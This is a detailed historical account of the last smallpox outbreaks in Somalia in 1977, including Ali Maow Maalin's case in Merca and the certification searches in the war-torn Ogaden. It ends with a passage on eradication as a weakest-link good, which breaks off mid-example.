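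Somalia recorded about 995,000 vaccinations in 1977. Surveys in the south found vaccination scars on at least 70% of people by August and at least 90% by September. These percentages may be too high, since people who fled vaccinators would also have avoided surveyors. But even a much smaller increase would have mattered to nomads who had started the year with almost no immunity.

### Distant camps and thorn enclosures

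Staff also disagreed about where to keep patients. Somali health workers had traditionally sent them to isolation camps, sometimes 100 kilometres from home. One practical reason was that guards could keep a villager indoors, but a nomadic band moved every week or two and would have to take its patient along. A camp also separated patients from the relatives and friends who expected to visit them, and it allowed a few guards to watch many people.

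Many adults with mild illness did not want to go to distant isolation camps, and their families did not want to send them. Herders also had animals to look after. To avoid the camps, some families stopped reporting cases and hid patients from searchers, which made cases harder to find.

The early camps also spread smallpox. Few provided enough food or shelter, and patients who felt well walked out past inadequate guards while still infectious. Relatives often accompanied a patient to the camp, and staff were careless about vaccinating them. Some patients had other skin diseases, so a family that brought a child with chickenpox could catch smallpox there and take it home.

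Foster and Deria studied what nomads would accept and settled on isolating patients in a *haro*, the circular fence of thorn bushes in which herders kept their animals at night. The patient stayed in an enclosure 10 to 20 metres across, with a lean-to shelter and a latrine, near the band's own camp. The patient received 5 shillings (80 US cents) a day from WHO funds to remain inside. Two to four members of the band were paid the same wage to build the fence, keep visitors out, bring food and water, and vaccinate everyone in the camp. When the band moved, a surveillance worker went with it to look for new cases and vaccinate the people it met.

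This arrangement was cheap, since three weeks' pay for one patient and three helpers would have come to about $67. It also removed much of the reason to hide the patient, since the family kept him or her close by and gained an income. But the guards were the patient's relatives or neighbours and might let a friend in. The programme accepted this risk in most areas and limited the harm from such visits by vaccinating the band.

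Some regions kept their isolation camps but improved conditions and supervision. Patients cooperated more readily when they were given new clothes on leaving. Staff could then burn the old ones, although clothing was a minor source of infection compared with close contact. The new clothes probably did more good as an advertisement. One observer called a discharged patient's outfit "a moving poster" for the camps. Nobody ran a controlled test of either solution, and staff changed the camps, the pay and the vaccination rules within a few months, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

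### The course of the epidemic

Somalia recorded 3,229 cases in 947 outbreaks in 1977. CDC explains that even a single case counted as an outbreak. The handwritten list that Khan and colleagues transcribed has 3,255 cases, perhaps because it includes some from 1976. About half of the year's cases were in Bay and another sixth in neighbouring Bakool. The monthly figures in *Somalia and Djibouti* show how the epidemic and the programme grew together:

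| Month, 1977 | Field staff | Cases reported | Outbreaks by month of first rash | Outbreaks lasting 14 days or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 138 (March) | 8 | 93 | 17 of 90 |
| April | 381 | 157 | 132 | 62 of 130 |
| May | 1,694 | 636 | 277 | 145 of 267 |
| June | 3,301 | 1,388 | 272 | 208 of 272 |
| July | 2,567 | 672 | 128 | 104 of 128 |
| August | 2,551 | 220 | 34 | 26 of 34 |
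| September | 2,081 | 118 | 6 | 2 of 6 |
| October | 1,676 | 27 | 4 | 4 of 4 |

Three more patients, who had fallen ill in October or earlier, were counted in November. Hanson places the peak in mid-July, but in the official figures it came in June, and reported cases halved in July. As smallpox disappeared from the larger settlements, nomads' share of outbreaks rose from half in April to three-quarters in June and over nine-tenths in July.

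Staff recorded only 13 deaths. Six of the dead were babies less than a month old, and none of the 13 had been vaccinated. Staff may have missed other deaths, because infants were the patients most likely to die, and only 47 of the 3,022 patients of known age were under one, a small number for a population with so many children.

The last column of the table gives the clearest sign that containment improved. Of the outbreaks that began between January and March, 19% ended within two weeks, compared with 81% of those that began in July. Outbreaks also became smaller. The share with ten or more cases fell from 20 of 93 to 5 of 128, while the share with a single case rose from 9 of 93 to 77 of 128.

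Better searching would have produced some of this change even if containment had stayed the same. By July staff were finding many small outbreaks they would have missed in the spring. Some of the single cases may not have been smallpox, because staff diagnosed most patients by looking at them. Still, 35 of the outbreaks that began between January and March lasted more than 60 days, compared with only one of those that began in July. By then there were far more searchers, so a long outbreak was less likely to escape notice than in the spring.

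### What else could have ended it

The rains are one alternative explanation for the epidemic's rise and decline. Cases rose after the rains began in March and herders started to move more, and they fell after the rains ended in June. In a dry month fewer bands would have set out for new grazing, but some would have crowded around the remaining wells, so dry weather could have slowed the epidemic or sped it up. Dry weather alone had not stopped smallpox in the months after June 1976. The epidemic also did not resume when unusually heavy rain fell in the autumn of 1977.

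A shortage of people left to infect could certainly have ended an outbreak within a small band, but it probably does not explain the wider decline of smallpox. Recorded cases amounted to about one person in a thousand nationwide, and to only 4% of the population even in the worst-affected area, around Baidoa and southern Bakool. If staff had missed nine cases out of ten there, infection would have made about 40% of the population immune, which would have slowed the epidemic considerably. But smallpox also declined in most of southern Somalia, where there were far fewer cases.

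Vaccination could have made many more people immune. With 90% of people immune, a patient who would otherwise have infected two others would infect 0.2 on average, and chains of infection would quickly end. But the August and September surveys came after the peak, so high coverage better explains why smallpox did not rebound in the autumn than why it began to fall in June.

The timing of the early decline suggests that the work began to have an effect before all the foreign help had arrived. On 12 August, CDC reported that the weekly number of newly detected cases was already falling in June, when the airlift was still under way or had just ended. New outbreaks had stopped increasing between May and June. The 1,694 people in the field in May, almost all of them Somalis, probably began to slow the epidemic, and the vehicles and additional staff then let the programme reach more distant camps.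 A graph CDC published in July showed the dates of rash for 418 patients peaking even earlier, in April, but CDC warned that a fuller search was needed to confirm this peak. The 418 were a minority of the cases then known, and patients who had fallen ill more recently were less likely to be included.

The last patient's rash appeared on 26 October, 161 days after the declaration of emergency on 18 May. The official history gives the interval as 141 days from the start of the emergency, and at one point counts it from the declaration, but 141 days before the rash was 7 June, in the middle of the airlift. The difference hardly changes the achievement, but the shorter figure leaves out almost three weeks in which local recruits were already searching and vaccinating.

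### What the epidemic cost

WHO spent about $348,000 on smallpox in Somalia in the ten years to the end of 1976, and $6.12 million from 1977 to 1979. It spent $3.9 million of the later sum in 1978 and 1979, after the last case, when the country had to complete two years of surveillance for certification. Spending in 1977 alone was still about six times the total for the previous decade. These figures cover WHO's own expenses, so they probably leave out much of what other governments gave in vehicles, flights and staff.

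The contrast overstates how much the epidemic added to the cost, and therefore how much prevention would have saved. Herders moved between Somalia and Ethiopia, so Somalia would have needed a long and costly search before certification even if smallpox had never become established there. A larger budget before 1976 would not have been enough by itself, because under the 1968 plan most of the extra money would have paid for vaccinations in the villages, not among the nomads.

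## The last outbreak: Merca, October 1977

At the end of September 1977, 29 villages in Somalia were still listed as infected, 21 of them with active cases. Between 1 and 23 October searchers found five more outbreaks, in which the most recent patient had fallen ill on 18 October. Heavy rain had again stopped most vehicles, so staff worked on foot or with camels and donkeys. They expected any remaining cases to be among nomads, but the next patient was a hospital cook in Merca, a busy port of 30,000 people.

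### From a short drive to the isolation camp

On the night of 12 October a vehicle was taking two children with smallpox from a nomad camp in Kurtuware district to an isolation camp near Merca, about 90 kilometres away. The driver stopped at the town's hospital to ask for directions. Ali Maow Maalin, a 23-year-old cook, offered to show him the way and got in.

Accounts differ on where they went. *Somalia and Djibouti* describes a ride of about 100 metres to the local smallpox office, while Henderson's memoir of the campaign, *Smallpox* (2009), says Maalin directed the driver some 200 yards to the camp itself. Jason Weisfeld, the CDC epidemiologist who later traced Maalin's contacts, recalled in a 2007 interview for *Smallpox eradication* that they drove to a team leader's house with the windows closed and the air conditioning running. He put the exposure at five minutes at most. Such brief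 contact seldom spread smallpox, but the air in the vehicle was confined, and one of the children, six-year-old Habiba Nur Ali, was so ill that she died two days later. She was the last person to die of naturally acquired smallpox.

Maalin felt feverish on 22 October, ten days after the drive. He went home to his rented room in a crowded part of town, about 200 metres from the hospital. Many friends, neighbours and colleagues visited him over the next three days. On 25 October the hospital admitted him with suspected malaria. He had more visitors there, walked freely around the wards and left the compound to collect his pay.

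Maalin developed a rash on the evening of 26 October. Hospital staff took it for chickenpox and sent him home the next day, and people went on visiting him there. By 29 October he suspected he had smallpox, but he kept quiet because he feared the isolation camp. A male nurse from the hospital reported him on 30 October. The smallpox staff confirmed that he had the disease and moved him to the camp. According to Hanson, they declared him cured on 26 November.

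### What should have stopped it

Henderson calls the case a classic example of "omissions and mistakes". The most serious mistake was arguably the children's journey, which brought two infectious patients from a remote camp into a port, though the official history describes it without criticism. By then the programme isolated most nomads with smallpox in a thorn enclosure beside their own camp. If it had done so here, Maalin would never have met the two patients.

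Maalin should also have been immune. He had worked as a temporary vaccinator for the smallpox programme, and the hospital required its employees to be vaccinated. Weisfeld believed that Maalin had been vaccinated, but that the vaccination had not taken and nobody had checked his arm. Henderson writes that Maalin had never been vaccinated.

Maalin's own explanation supports Henderson. Hassan (2002), in *Disease victim urges Somali children to gulp down vaccine*, reports that Maalin could not bear the thought of the needle, so he rolled up his left sleeve and pretended he had already had the injection. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Remembering Ali Maalin* (2018) tells much the same story. But this is a recollection from 25 years later, when Maalin was working to persuade parents to accept polio vaccine, and other details in the same interview are wrong or doubtful:

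- He said he fell ill about a month after the drive, which is longer than smallpox takes to incubate.
- He said he went to a traditional healer instead of the hospital, although the hospital had admitted him.
- He remembered recovering after 55 days, but staff declared him cured 35 days after his fever began.

The story about the needle may still be true, since he told it more than once and it reflected badly on him. Whichever version is right, a look at his arm would have shown that he had no vaccination scar. Staff tracing his contacts found six other hospital employees without a scar, so one man's fear of needles cannot explain why the rule failed.

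The programme had another chance to protect Maalin after the drive, when staff traced the children's contacts. They had contained the outbreak in the children's camp by 18 October but overlooked Maalin, who had been with the children only briefly, after office hours. The driver, however, knew that a hospital worker had ridden with them. In the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's account, which relies partly on a colleague's memories, the driver asked him whether he had been vaccinated, and Maalin told him not to worry about it. If staff had questioned the driver, they could have vaccinated Maalin at once. Even if the vaccine had come too late, they would have known to isolate him when his fever began, four days before the rash.

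Malaria was a reasonable first guess for a fever in southern Somalia. The chickenpox diagnosis is harder to excuse, because smallpox patients had stopped at the same hospital two weeks earlier. Weisfeld thought the staff ruled out smallpox because they believed Maalin had been vaccinated. Khan and colleagues report that by then the programme also required specimens from chickenpox patients, particularly unvaccinated ones. But the result would probably have come too late to help, since results from the first Mogadishu specimens had taken nearly two weeks.

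Maalin's silence did less harm than the wrong diagnosis. The nurse reported him only a day after Maalin began to suspect smallpox, but the hospital had sent him home three days before that report. Still, even though he had worked for the programme, Maalin feared the camp, as had the nomads who hid their sick earlier that year.

### Closing off the town

Weisfeld and a Czechoslovak colleague, Karl Markvart, moved to Merca to direct the response. The hospital stopped admitting patients. Staff vaccinated everyone inside, quarantined the existing patients and put up warning signs. Police guarded the compound day and night.

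Vaccination teams then went to the 50 houses around Maalin's home, listed the residents by name and vaccinated them. They later did the same in all 792 houses in his ward. Each team had two smallpox workers, a policeman and a local political leader. The official history does not mention force, but the policeman must have made it harder to refuse. Weisfeld helped to supervise vaccination at night, when more people were at home.

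With help from the police, the programme set up a checkpoint on the road into Merca and three more on footpaths. Workers there recorded who arrived and left. According to the official history, they vaccinated everyone who passed, but Weisfeld remembered them vaccinating only people who had not been vaccinated recently.

Between 31 October and 14 November the programme vaccinated 54,777 people. That was nearly twice the population of Merca, so the total must include many travellers and people from the surrounding countryside, and perhaps some people who were vaccinated twice. It was about one in eighteen of the vaccinations Somalia recorded that year.

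Teams searched the whole town for new cases every week for six weeks. They held public meetings to explain what had happened and advertised the 200-shilling reward. They also searched the entire Lower Shabelle region, house by house, once a month for five months.

### Tracing his contacts

Weisfeld's main task was to find the people Maalin might have infected. He got to know Maalin in the isolation camp and gradually drew up a list of Maalin's contacts. The official history, which cites a 1980 paper by Deria and colleagues, counts 91 people who had been face to face with him. Another 70 had been in the hospital at the same time but did not recall seeing him. The total of 161 matches the number Weisfeld gave in 2007.

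An early WHO report, which CDC published in January 1978, gives 211 contacts without explanation, compared with 161 in the official history. The extra 50 may have been relatives of the contacts, since Weisfeld's team also vaccinated and monitored families. The figure of 161 is probably the better count of people Maalin himself could have exposed, because the official history breaks it down by type of contact and vaccination history.

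Staff reached nearly all the face-to-face contacts within 24 hours, although some lived as far as 120 kilometres away. They vaccinated these contacts and took their temperatures every day for 18 days, long enough for nearly any infection to cause symptoms. Five people developed a fever and stayed isolated at home, but none of them developed a rash. The 70 others had no fever.

Weisfeld remembered a different schedule, in which health workers on motorcycles made checks every two days for six weeks. Both accounts could be right if the checks became less frequent after the first 18 days, but he may have been thinking of the six weeks of searches in the town.

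### Why nobody else fell ill

A patient in Merca could infect many more people than a patient in a small, isolated nomad camp. Maalin had been face to face with dozens of people, perhaps hundreds, and could not name them all. Some had come to the hospital from distant villages and then gone home. Anyone he infected would probably have developed a rash around mid-November, shortly before the pilgrimage to Mecca that had worried health officials since May.

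A town was easier to seal off and search than the bush. The houses were in fixed places, so teams could list the residents and return the following week. Four checkpoints covered the ways in and out.

The timing of Maalin's illness also helped limit the spread. Most of his walks around the hospital came before the rash, when he was less likely to infect others. The main risk lasted about four days, from the evening of 26 October until his isolation on 30 October, and he spent most of that time in his room.

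The hospital sent him home because it thought he had chickenpox, and he continued to receive visitors. Later tributes give him and the hospital too much credit. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative writes that the hospital told him to stay at home once it found out he was sick, and WNYC's *Last Person To Get Smallpox Dedicated His Life To Ending Polio* (2013) describes him as careful not to spread the disease.

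Most of the people he met were already protected. Of the 91 face-to-face contacts, 58 had been successfully vaccinated in the previous three years and another 21 before that. Only 12 had no vaccination scar: the six hospital employees, five patients or visitors, and one personal friend. If 87% of contacts were immune, a patient who would otherwise have infected two people would infect about 0.3 on average. The emergency vaccinations may also have protected some of the other 12, because the vaccine could often prevent smallpox if given within about three days of exposure.

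Luck probably also played a part. If each of the 12 had a one-in-ten chance of catching smallpox, the chance that all of them would escape was about 28%. With a one-in-twenty chance each, it was about 54%. These odds are illustrative but plausible for people who did not live with the patient. By then it was not unusual for a patient to infect nobody, and each of the four outbreaks that began in Somalia that October had only one case.

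The outcome in Merca provides little evidence of how well the mass vaccination worked, because Maalin was already in isolation when it began and none of his contacts fell ill. The vaccination would have mattered if a contact had fallen ill and exposed other people in the town. The programme could not have known at the time that this would not happen, and waiting to find out would have been reckless.

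On 29 December, after a nationwide search found no more cases, staff took Merca off the list of outbreaks. It was the last place on the list, but two more years of searching were needed before anyone could certify that smallpox was gone.

### Maalin's later life and the Birmingham infections

Maalin stayed in the Merca area. Weisfeld found him selling medicines in a small roadside town there in the mid-1990s. WNYC reports that he became a polio vaccinator in 2004 and used the story of his own illness to win over parents and militia leaders who distrusted the vaccine. He fell ill during a polio campaign in 2013 and died of malaria on 22 July, aged 59.

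Maalin was the last person to catch smallpox through natural spread, but two people in England caught it the following year. *Cases of high consequence infectious diseases identified in the UK, 1962–2023* identifies them as Janet Parker, a photographer at a medical school where researchers worked on smallpox, and her mother. Parker died on 11 September 1978, the last person known to have died of the disease. Her mother, the last person known to have caught it, survived. Experts still dispute how the virus reached Parker from the laboratory in Birmingham, but it came from a strain researchers were growing there, not from an undetected outbreak in Somalia or elsewhere.

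## Proving the disease was gone across a war front

The Ogaden was the hardest place to search in the two years after Maalin's rash. Ethiopia's last known patient had lived there, herders crossed it on their way to and from Somalia, and from July 1977 the Somali army occupied it. If smallpox was still spreading there, it could return to either country.

### What certification required

A WHO scientific group chose the two-year interval in 1967 without much discussion, and *The Certification of Eradication*, the official history's chapter on the method, calls the choice arbitrary. Later experience gave it some support. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, health workers found outbreaks after they thought smallpox had stopped spreading, but the longest gap was 34 weeks. WHO's smallpox staff eventually thought one year would be enough where searching had stayed intensive, but they kept two years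 to be safe.

Looking for visible cases was enough to check whether smallpox was gone, because it had no animal host and the few people who caught it without symptoms did not pass it on. But two years without a reported case meant little unless somebody would have noticed one. The chapter argues that a longer wait could make up for weaker searching, because smallpox would run out of people to infect in remote regions and could not stay hidden in towns. The claim about remote regions resembles the belief that had misled WHO about Somalia. After the long outbreaks among Somali nomads, nobody could safely assume that the disease would die out in the Ogaden by itself.

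Governments would stop vaccinating only if they believed smallpox was gone, so WHO relied on outside experts rather than certifying its own success. Each country wrote a report on its programme, and a commission of these experts checked it by visiting places the commission chose. The first commission, in South America in 1973, had a Brazilian health official as its chairman and examined the records superficially. After that, with few exceptions, WHO kept officials off commissions that were judging their own countries. It also appointed experts from neighbouring countries, which had the most to lose from a mistake. A commission could either accept that smallpox was gone or specify what further work it required.

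### Testing chickenpox patients

In western Africa, where variola major had been common, the age of the youngest child with pockmarks showed roughly when smallpox had last been there. This method did not work in the Horn, because variola minor scarred fewer than 10% of its survivors. When Zdenek Jezek and a colleague examined Somali patients a year after they recovered, only 7% had five or more facial pockmarks, the number that surveyors took as a probable sign of smallpox. At that rate, an outbreak of 20 people had nearly a one-in-four chance of leaving nobody with that many.

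Teams therefore looked for chickenpox. If they could find most outbreaks of chickenpox, they would probably also find smallpox, and laboratory tests would reveal any smallpox they had misdiagnosed as chickenpox. An electron microscope could distinguish the chickenpox virus from a poxvirus, and growing a poxvirus could show whether it was variola or vaccinia, the virus in the vaccine. WHO's reference laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow tested 288 specimens in 1974 and 4,650 in 1978. Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia together supplied roughly three in every four specimens during 1978 and 1979.

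In the parts of Ethiopia that the government controlled, searchers worked through some 20,000 farmers' associations, cooperatives of 500 to 1,000 people each. They were supposed to visit every association four times in 1977, but they missed 14% and visited others repeatedly. Keith Dumbell, a British virologist, and P. N. Shrestha, who had run Nepal's smallpox programme, came in June 1978 to prepare for the commission. After their visit, WHO and the government replaced the repeated, incomplete searches with a single thorough one.

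Between November 1978 and April 1979 the searchers reached 20,322 of the 20,828 associations, according to *The Completion of Global Certification*. Their supervisors investigated 7,260 cases of fever with rash and found no smallpox. Teams also returned to the sites of the last outbreaks in 64 of the 99 districts that had reported smallpox since 1971. They found two outbreaks that the programme had missed, but both occurred before August 1976. Fighting and resettlement prevented visits to the other 35 districts, most of them in Eritrea and the Ogaden.

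### The kidnappings of 1977

Early in 1977 the Ethiopian programme sent four WHO epidemiologists to strengthen the search in the Ogaden, but unrest largely confined them to the main towns. In April guerrillas seized William Waugh, a Canadian helicopter pilot for the programme, near the town of Gode. On 7 April Waugh sent a note to Ehsan Shafa of WHO saying that his captors would kill him unless they were paid 40,000 Ethiopian dollars. They released him four days later without receiving the money.

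Claudio do Amaral, a Brazilian epidemiologist, had two such experiences. In May he went too close to the border while checking a rumour and was detained in Somalia for two days. On 3 June he set out from the town of Warder with two interpreters, a driver and an Ethiopian surveillance officer to see a suspected smallpox patient 120 kilometres away. According to his account in *Ethiopia, Yemen and Democratic Yemen*, two men with sub-machine-guns opened fire on the car. Others joined them, took everything the team had and made the team lie on the ground. Do Amaral thought he was about to die. A leader of the Western Somalia Liberation Front told the team that they had no right to be there and that his men could free or kill them as they chose.

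The programme's aircraft found the car the next evening. When the aircraft returned the following morning, the guerrillas held a gun to do Amaral's head and told him to radio the helicopter pilot to land. He convinced them that radio contact was impossible. They then told him to take off his shirt so that the pilot would see a white man, and he refused, arguing that nobody could make out skin colour from so far away. Four local employees of the Ethiopian programme volunteered to be dropped near the site to look for the team, but they learned nothing.

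That afternoon a vaccinator arrived from the village do Amaral had been trying to reach and told him that the patient had chickenpox. Three days later a more senior guerrilla leader surprised him by knowing the names and stations of all the WHO epidemiologists. The guerrillas handed the team to the Somali security authorities on 11 June, and do Amaral flew back to Addis Ababa on 22 June.

The United Nations Economic Commission for Africa, based in Addis Ababa, cabled WHO that WHO epidemiologists were taking unacceptable risks. Isao Arita flew in to meet the commission's security officials. They agreed that withdrawing the epidemiologists would in practice end the search and set back certification for the whole world. WHO and Ethiopian staff would therefore continue a minimum of work in the Ogaden, with a plan for emergency evacuation.

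The case for staying was good, since the epidemic in southern Somalia was then at its height and infected herders could have crossed the border at any time. Between April and June the Ethiopian programme investigated 168 rumours of smallpox, 32 of them passed on by Somali staff. None of its specimens contained variola virus. The compromise lasted only a few weeks, until the Somali army overran the Ogaden in the second half of July. WHO's staff left, and the Ethiopian search there stopped until March 1978.

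### A belt on one side and border posts on the other

Arita and the Ethiopian staff responded by setting up a belt of vaccination and case searches along the edge of the highlands, which Ethiopia still held, from Djibouti to the Kenyan border. From September to December 1977, teams visited about 55% of the belt's farmers' associations each month and had reached nearly all of them by the end. They investigated 348 suspected cases and sent 272 specimens for testing, but found no smallpox. The belt could protect the highlands and might detect an infected traveller coming out of the desert, but it gave little information about people who stayed there.

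To search the desert itself, WHO had to work from Somalia. Arita first tried, without success, to cooperate with the International Committee of the Red Cross, which was helping wounded soldiers in the occupied area. In early September he met privately with senior WHO and Somali staff in Mogadishu. They decided to ask the Western Somalia Liberation Front for access and to run searches from posts along the border.

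Five WHO epidemiologists took charge of the posts. Several of them, including Bert van Ramshorst, had worked in the Ogaden for the Ethiopian programme and still had the programme's maps. The Somali army would not let them cross the border, so they recruited people on the Ethiopian side. Many of the Ethiopian programme's local workers had stayed when the Somali army took the territory, and they were glad to have their jobs back.

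The 143 searchers, mostly on foot, visited 599 villages and 383 watering places. They put up posters about the reward and brought specimens back to the border. In November a messenger told Arita that the guerrillas had agreed to let WHO's own staff into the Ogaden. Mohamed El Naggar, an Egyptian epidemiologist whom many people there already knew, went in with a Somali colleague.

El Naggar began in Borena and El Kere, two districts next to the part of Somalia where smallpox had lasted until October. Of the 12 rumours that no WHO epidemiologist had yet checked, 11 came from this area. His 20 searchers visited 33,000 houses, and an independent check found that they had reached 94.6% of their assigned houses. About half of the households knew of the reward. Rabie Khattab, who succeeded El Naggar in January 1978, extended the work to two more districts. The work ended in early March, when the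 Ethiopian army returned.

*Somalia and Djibouti* gives a different account of how WHO's staff entered the Ogaden and does not mention the guerrillas' agreement. According to the chapter, diplomatic restrictions barred them from entering officially, but they cared more about smallpox than protocol and went in on their own initiative. Both accounts may be true, since the guerrillas could offer safe passage, but the land was legally Ethiopian and WHO presumably had no official permission from Ethiopia to enter it from the Somali side.

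### Health officials from both sides meet in Nairobi

On 26 September 1977, two months after the invasion, smallpox staff from Ethiopia and Somalia met in Nairobi with colleagues from Kenya, Sudan and Djibouti. Arita and Wilfred Koinange of Kenya had worked hard to persuade reluctant governments to take part. The Ethiopian and Somali programme directors, Yemane Tekeste and Abdullahi Deria, attended the three-day meeting.

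The delegates exchanged information on their searches and agreed to intensify them for another 12 months. They gave particular attention to displaced people and to remote areas where earlier searches might have been incomplete or badly done. Somalia's health services had sharply criticized Ethiopia's work in the Ogaden for years, but both countries now had a reason to cooperate, because neither could be certified free of smallpox while the other might still have it.

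The meeting also dealt with the fear that pilgrims would carry variola minor to Mecca. Somalia sent smallpox teams with its pilgrims, and Saudi health workers vaccinated every Somali on arrival, even those already vaccinated. Medical officers visited the Ethiopian and Somali camps at least twice a week. None of the 22 specimens they sent for testing contained variola virus.

Somalia's delegates missed the next meeting, in April 1978, because of confusion over visas. The delegates who attended asked WHO to offer a reward to the first person anywhere in the world to report an active case. The World Health Assembly set the reward at $1,000, but nobody collected it.

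### Could the searchers be trusted?

The former Ethiopian workers had not been paid since their old programme stopped, and suspected cases meant more work for them, so they had a reason to report rumours even if they had heard none. Reports of smallpox kept arriving through the autumn and winter. *The Completion of Global Certification* counts 219 rumours, while *Somalia and Djibouti* counts 410 between August 1977 and February 1978. The larger figure may include rumours from El Naggar's and Khattab's searches, but neither chapter explains the difference.

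False rumours wasted time but were unlikely to hide an epidemic. Searchers who were paid to find nothing, or who reported on places they never visited, would have been far more dangerous. To guard against this, supervisors and searchers kept daily log-books, and other staff checked the entries. On some trips, searchers left coded cards in the villages, which a second group later collected. A card proved that somebody had been to a village, but not that the searcher had found the herders camping nearby.

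Laboratory tests provided a check that did not depend on the searchers' honesty, as long as the specimens came from real patients. Staff collected 151 specimens in the Ogaden between July 1977 and March 1978, half of them in El Kere, where Ethiopia's last known case had occurred. None yielded variola virus, but four contained small numbers of pox particles.

Two of these four specimens grew vaccinia virus. Searchers had been loosening scabs with needles they had already used for vaccination, so vaccine contamination is a convincing explanation. Nothing grew from the other two. A WHO epidemiologist investigated the source of one and ruled out smallpox. The other came from a patient in El Kere in July 1977, whom nobody was able to re-examine.

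That patient probably did not have smallpox either. Scabs from smallpox patients usually contained a great deal of virus, so a few particles that would not grow more likely came from contamination. But if the patient did have smallpox, the disease was present in Ethiopia 11 months after its supposed last case. Searchers then worked intensively in El Kere from August to March and found no smallpox. An infection that continued through those months would have passed through about 16 generations of transmission undetected.

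### How strong was the evidence?

All 151 specimens from the Ogaden tested negative for smallpox. If they had been chosen at random, smallpox probably caused less than 2% of the rashes there, because at 2% there would have been only about a 5% chance of getting no positives. But the specimens were not a random sample. Staff concentrated on the places that worried them most, which made the test stronger there, but they could not take specimens from people they never met. Several specimens may also have come from the same chickenpox outbreak, in which case they amounted to fewer than 151 separate tests.

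Even a reliable upper limit of 2% would not have been enough for certification, because a single infected band could start another epidemic. The tests were better evidence against a large outbreak. In Somalia, 30% of the specimens collected in 1977 contained variola virus. If the Ogaden had had a similar epidemic, the laboratories would almost certainly have found it.

The length of the search was better evidence against a small hidden outbreak. At about two weeks per generation, smallpox would have had to pass through some 50 generations to last from October 1977 to October 1979. Those two years are nearly five times as long as the 22 weeks it lasted in the Mandeelo band. It would therefore have had to spread through several bands in turn without searchers finding it in any of them.

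A chain of infection was also unlikely to stay small for so long, because most small chains die out and those that last usually grow and become easier to find. Suppose each patient infected one other person on average, with the number varying by chance. Only about one chain in 27 would last for 50 generations, and those that did would by then average about 27 patients at a time. The infection rate in this example is invented, and a different rate would change the figures but not the general pattern.

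This argument holds only if searches continued throughout the two years. In the interior of the Ogaden, searches from Somalia covered only the first four or five months after Maalin's rash. The Ethiopian programme took over in March 1978, but the Ethiopian army held mainly the towns, and guerrilla attacks prevented normal searching elsewhere. By 1979 the programme could search along the western edge. The fighting therefore left more than a year in which a herder with smallpox could have gone unnoticed in the desert.

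Searches in neighbouring countries partly filled this gap. Many people from the Ogaden crossed into Somalia, Djibouti and Kenya to escape the war or find grazing, and would probably have brought smallpox with them if it had still been spreading. Kenyan teams sometimes crossed into Ethiopia to check rumours. They could not reach the places involved in three of these rumours, so they passed the details to Ethiopia through WHO in Geneva.

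Somalia, where herders from the Ogaden were most likely to go, carried out the most thorough search. In late 1977 WHO warned, in a report reprinted by the CDC, that the programme could not be sure it had found every outbreak until it restored complete searches. Staff searched the country six times in 1978, though they did not reach every district in the first three months. They investigated 19,623 cases of fever with rash that year and another 11,576 in the first nine months of 1979. In surveys between July 1978 and June 1979, 67–76% of the nomads interviewed had seen a searcher, a great improvement on 1976. None of the 2,720 specimens from the two years contained variola virus.

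A survey of refugees provided only weak evidence that there had been no smallpox in 1977. In February 1978 staff examined 12,822 people in 12 camps in Somalia, and nobody reported having seen smallpox since 1974. But smallpox had certainly been present in the Ogaden as late as August 1976, so either these refugees came from areas it had not reached, or they had forgotten or concealed what they had seen.

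### The commissions' verdict

Seven experts toured Ethiopia in April 1979 under Jan Kostrzewski, a Polish epidemiologist. They visited 70 of the country's 102 districts, mainly in the highlands. The final commission, which Kostrzewski also chaired, could therefore concentrate on the Ogaden when it came in October. Its members used helicopters and a small plane to reach places without usable roads. Three other commissions visited Djibouti, Kenya and Somalia the same month.

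The commissions paid particular attention to the laboratory results. The four countries had sent in 6,671 specimens during 1978 and 1979, and all were negative. Each commission concluded that its country had been free of smallpox for at least two years.

For the Ogaden, the Ethiopian commission relied heavily on a detailed report about the searches during the Somali occupation. WHO still considered the report politically sensitive in October 1979 and let only a few people see it. *Somalia and Djibouti* does not explain why it was sensitive, but the report described WHO's work on Ethiopian land that a foreign army had occupied. Some people who had seen only the published evidence doubted that the commission could be certain about the Ogaden.

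Their doubts were reasonable, since the public record left out much of what the commission knew about the area that mattered most. Secrecy may have helped WHO keep working with both governments, but it weakened certification, which was meant to convince people outside the campaign. Even the full report would not have answered every question, because it covered only the months of the occupation.

On 26 October 1979, two years after Maalin's rash, Kostrzewski presented the commissions' verdict in Nairobi. Halfdan Mahler, WHO's Director-General, cabled every member state that he personally believed smallpox was gone from the world. The final decision was up to Fenner's Global Commission of about 20 experts. It would not have met the independence rule for country commissions, because its members included Henderson, Deria and Koinange, who had helped run the campaign. On 9 December, after also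 accepting the evidence from China and Cambodia, the commission certified that smallpox had been eradicated.

The World Health Assembly accepted this conclusion unanimously on 8 May 1980. As countries stopped vaccinating, the number of people who could catch smallpox grew every year, so any surviving chain of infection should have become easier to notice. No naturally acquired case has been found since Maalin's, which is much stronger evidence that smallpox was gone from the Ogaden than any the commissions could have had in 1979.

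## What kinds of holdout can defeat a global campaign, and what has worked against each

By the end of 1975 WHO knew of endemic smallpox only in Ethiopia, but travellers could still carry it from there to countries that had got rid of it. Economists call a benefit like eradication a weakest-link good, because everybody receives only as much of it as the smallest contributor provides.

With most shared benefits, contributions add up. If one factory refuses to cut its smoke, the others can cut theirs further and the air will still be cleaner. A weakest-link good is more like a fence around a common pasture, where each farmer maintains one stretch and the sheep get out through the worst stretch. Each farmer has a strong reason to do their part, because nobody else can make up for a gap. But if one farmer is sure to leave a gap, the others have little reason to repair their own stretches.

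In *Global Disease Eradication* (2003), Scott Barrett, an economist then at Johns Hopkins University, gives a formula for the immunity needed to eliminate a disease from a country. The immune share of the population must reach 1 − 1/R₀, where R₀ is the average number of people one patient infects in a population with no immunity. For polio, Barrett puts R₀ at about 6, which makes the threshold about 83%.

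Eradication requires even the country with the lowest immunity to reach the threshold. If two countries immunise 95% of their people and a third only 60%, the average is 83%, but polio keeps spreading in the third. Barrett assumes that people mix evenly within each country, but Somalia in 1977 had the same problem inside its borders, because most villagers were immune and most southern nomads were not.

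### When other countries should pay

Suppose ten countries each have a disease under control. Eliminating it would cost each country $6 million. Once it is gone from all ten, each would save $10 million by ending vaccination, but if even one country keeps the disease, the others must keep vaccinating and save nothing.

- If all ten eliminate the disease, each gains $4 million.
- If nine eliminate it and one does not, the nine lose $6 million each.
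- If none of them tries, nobody gains or loses anything.

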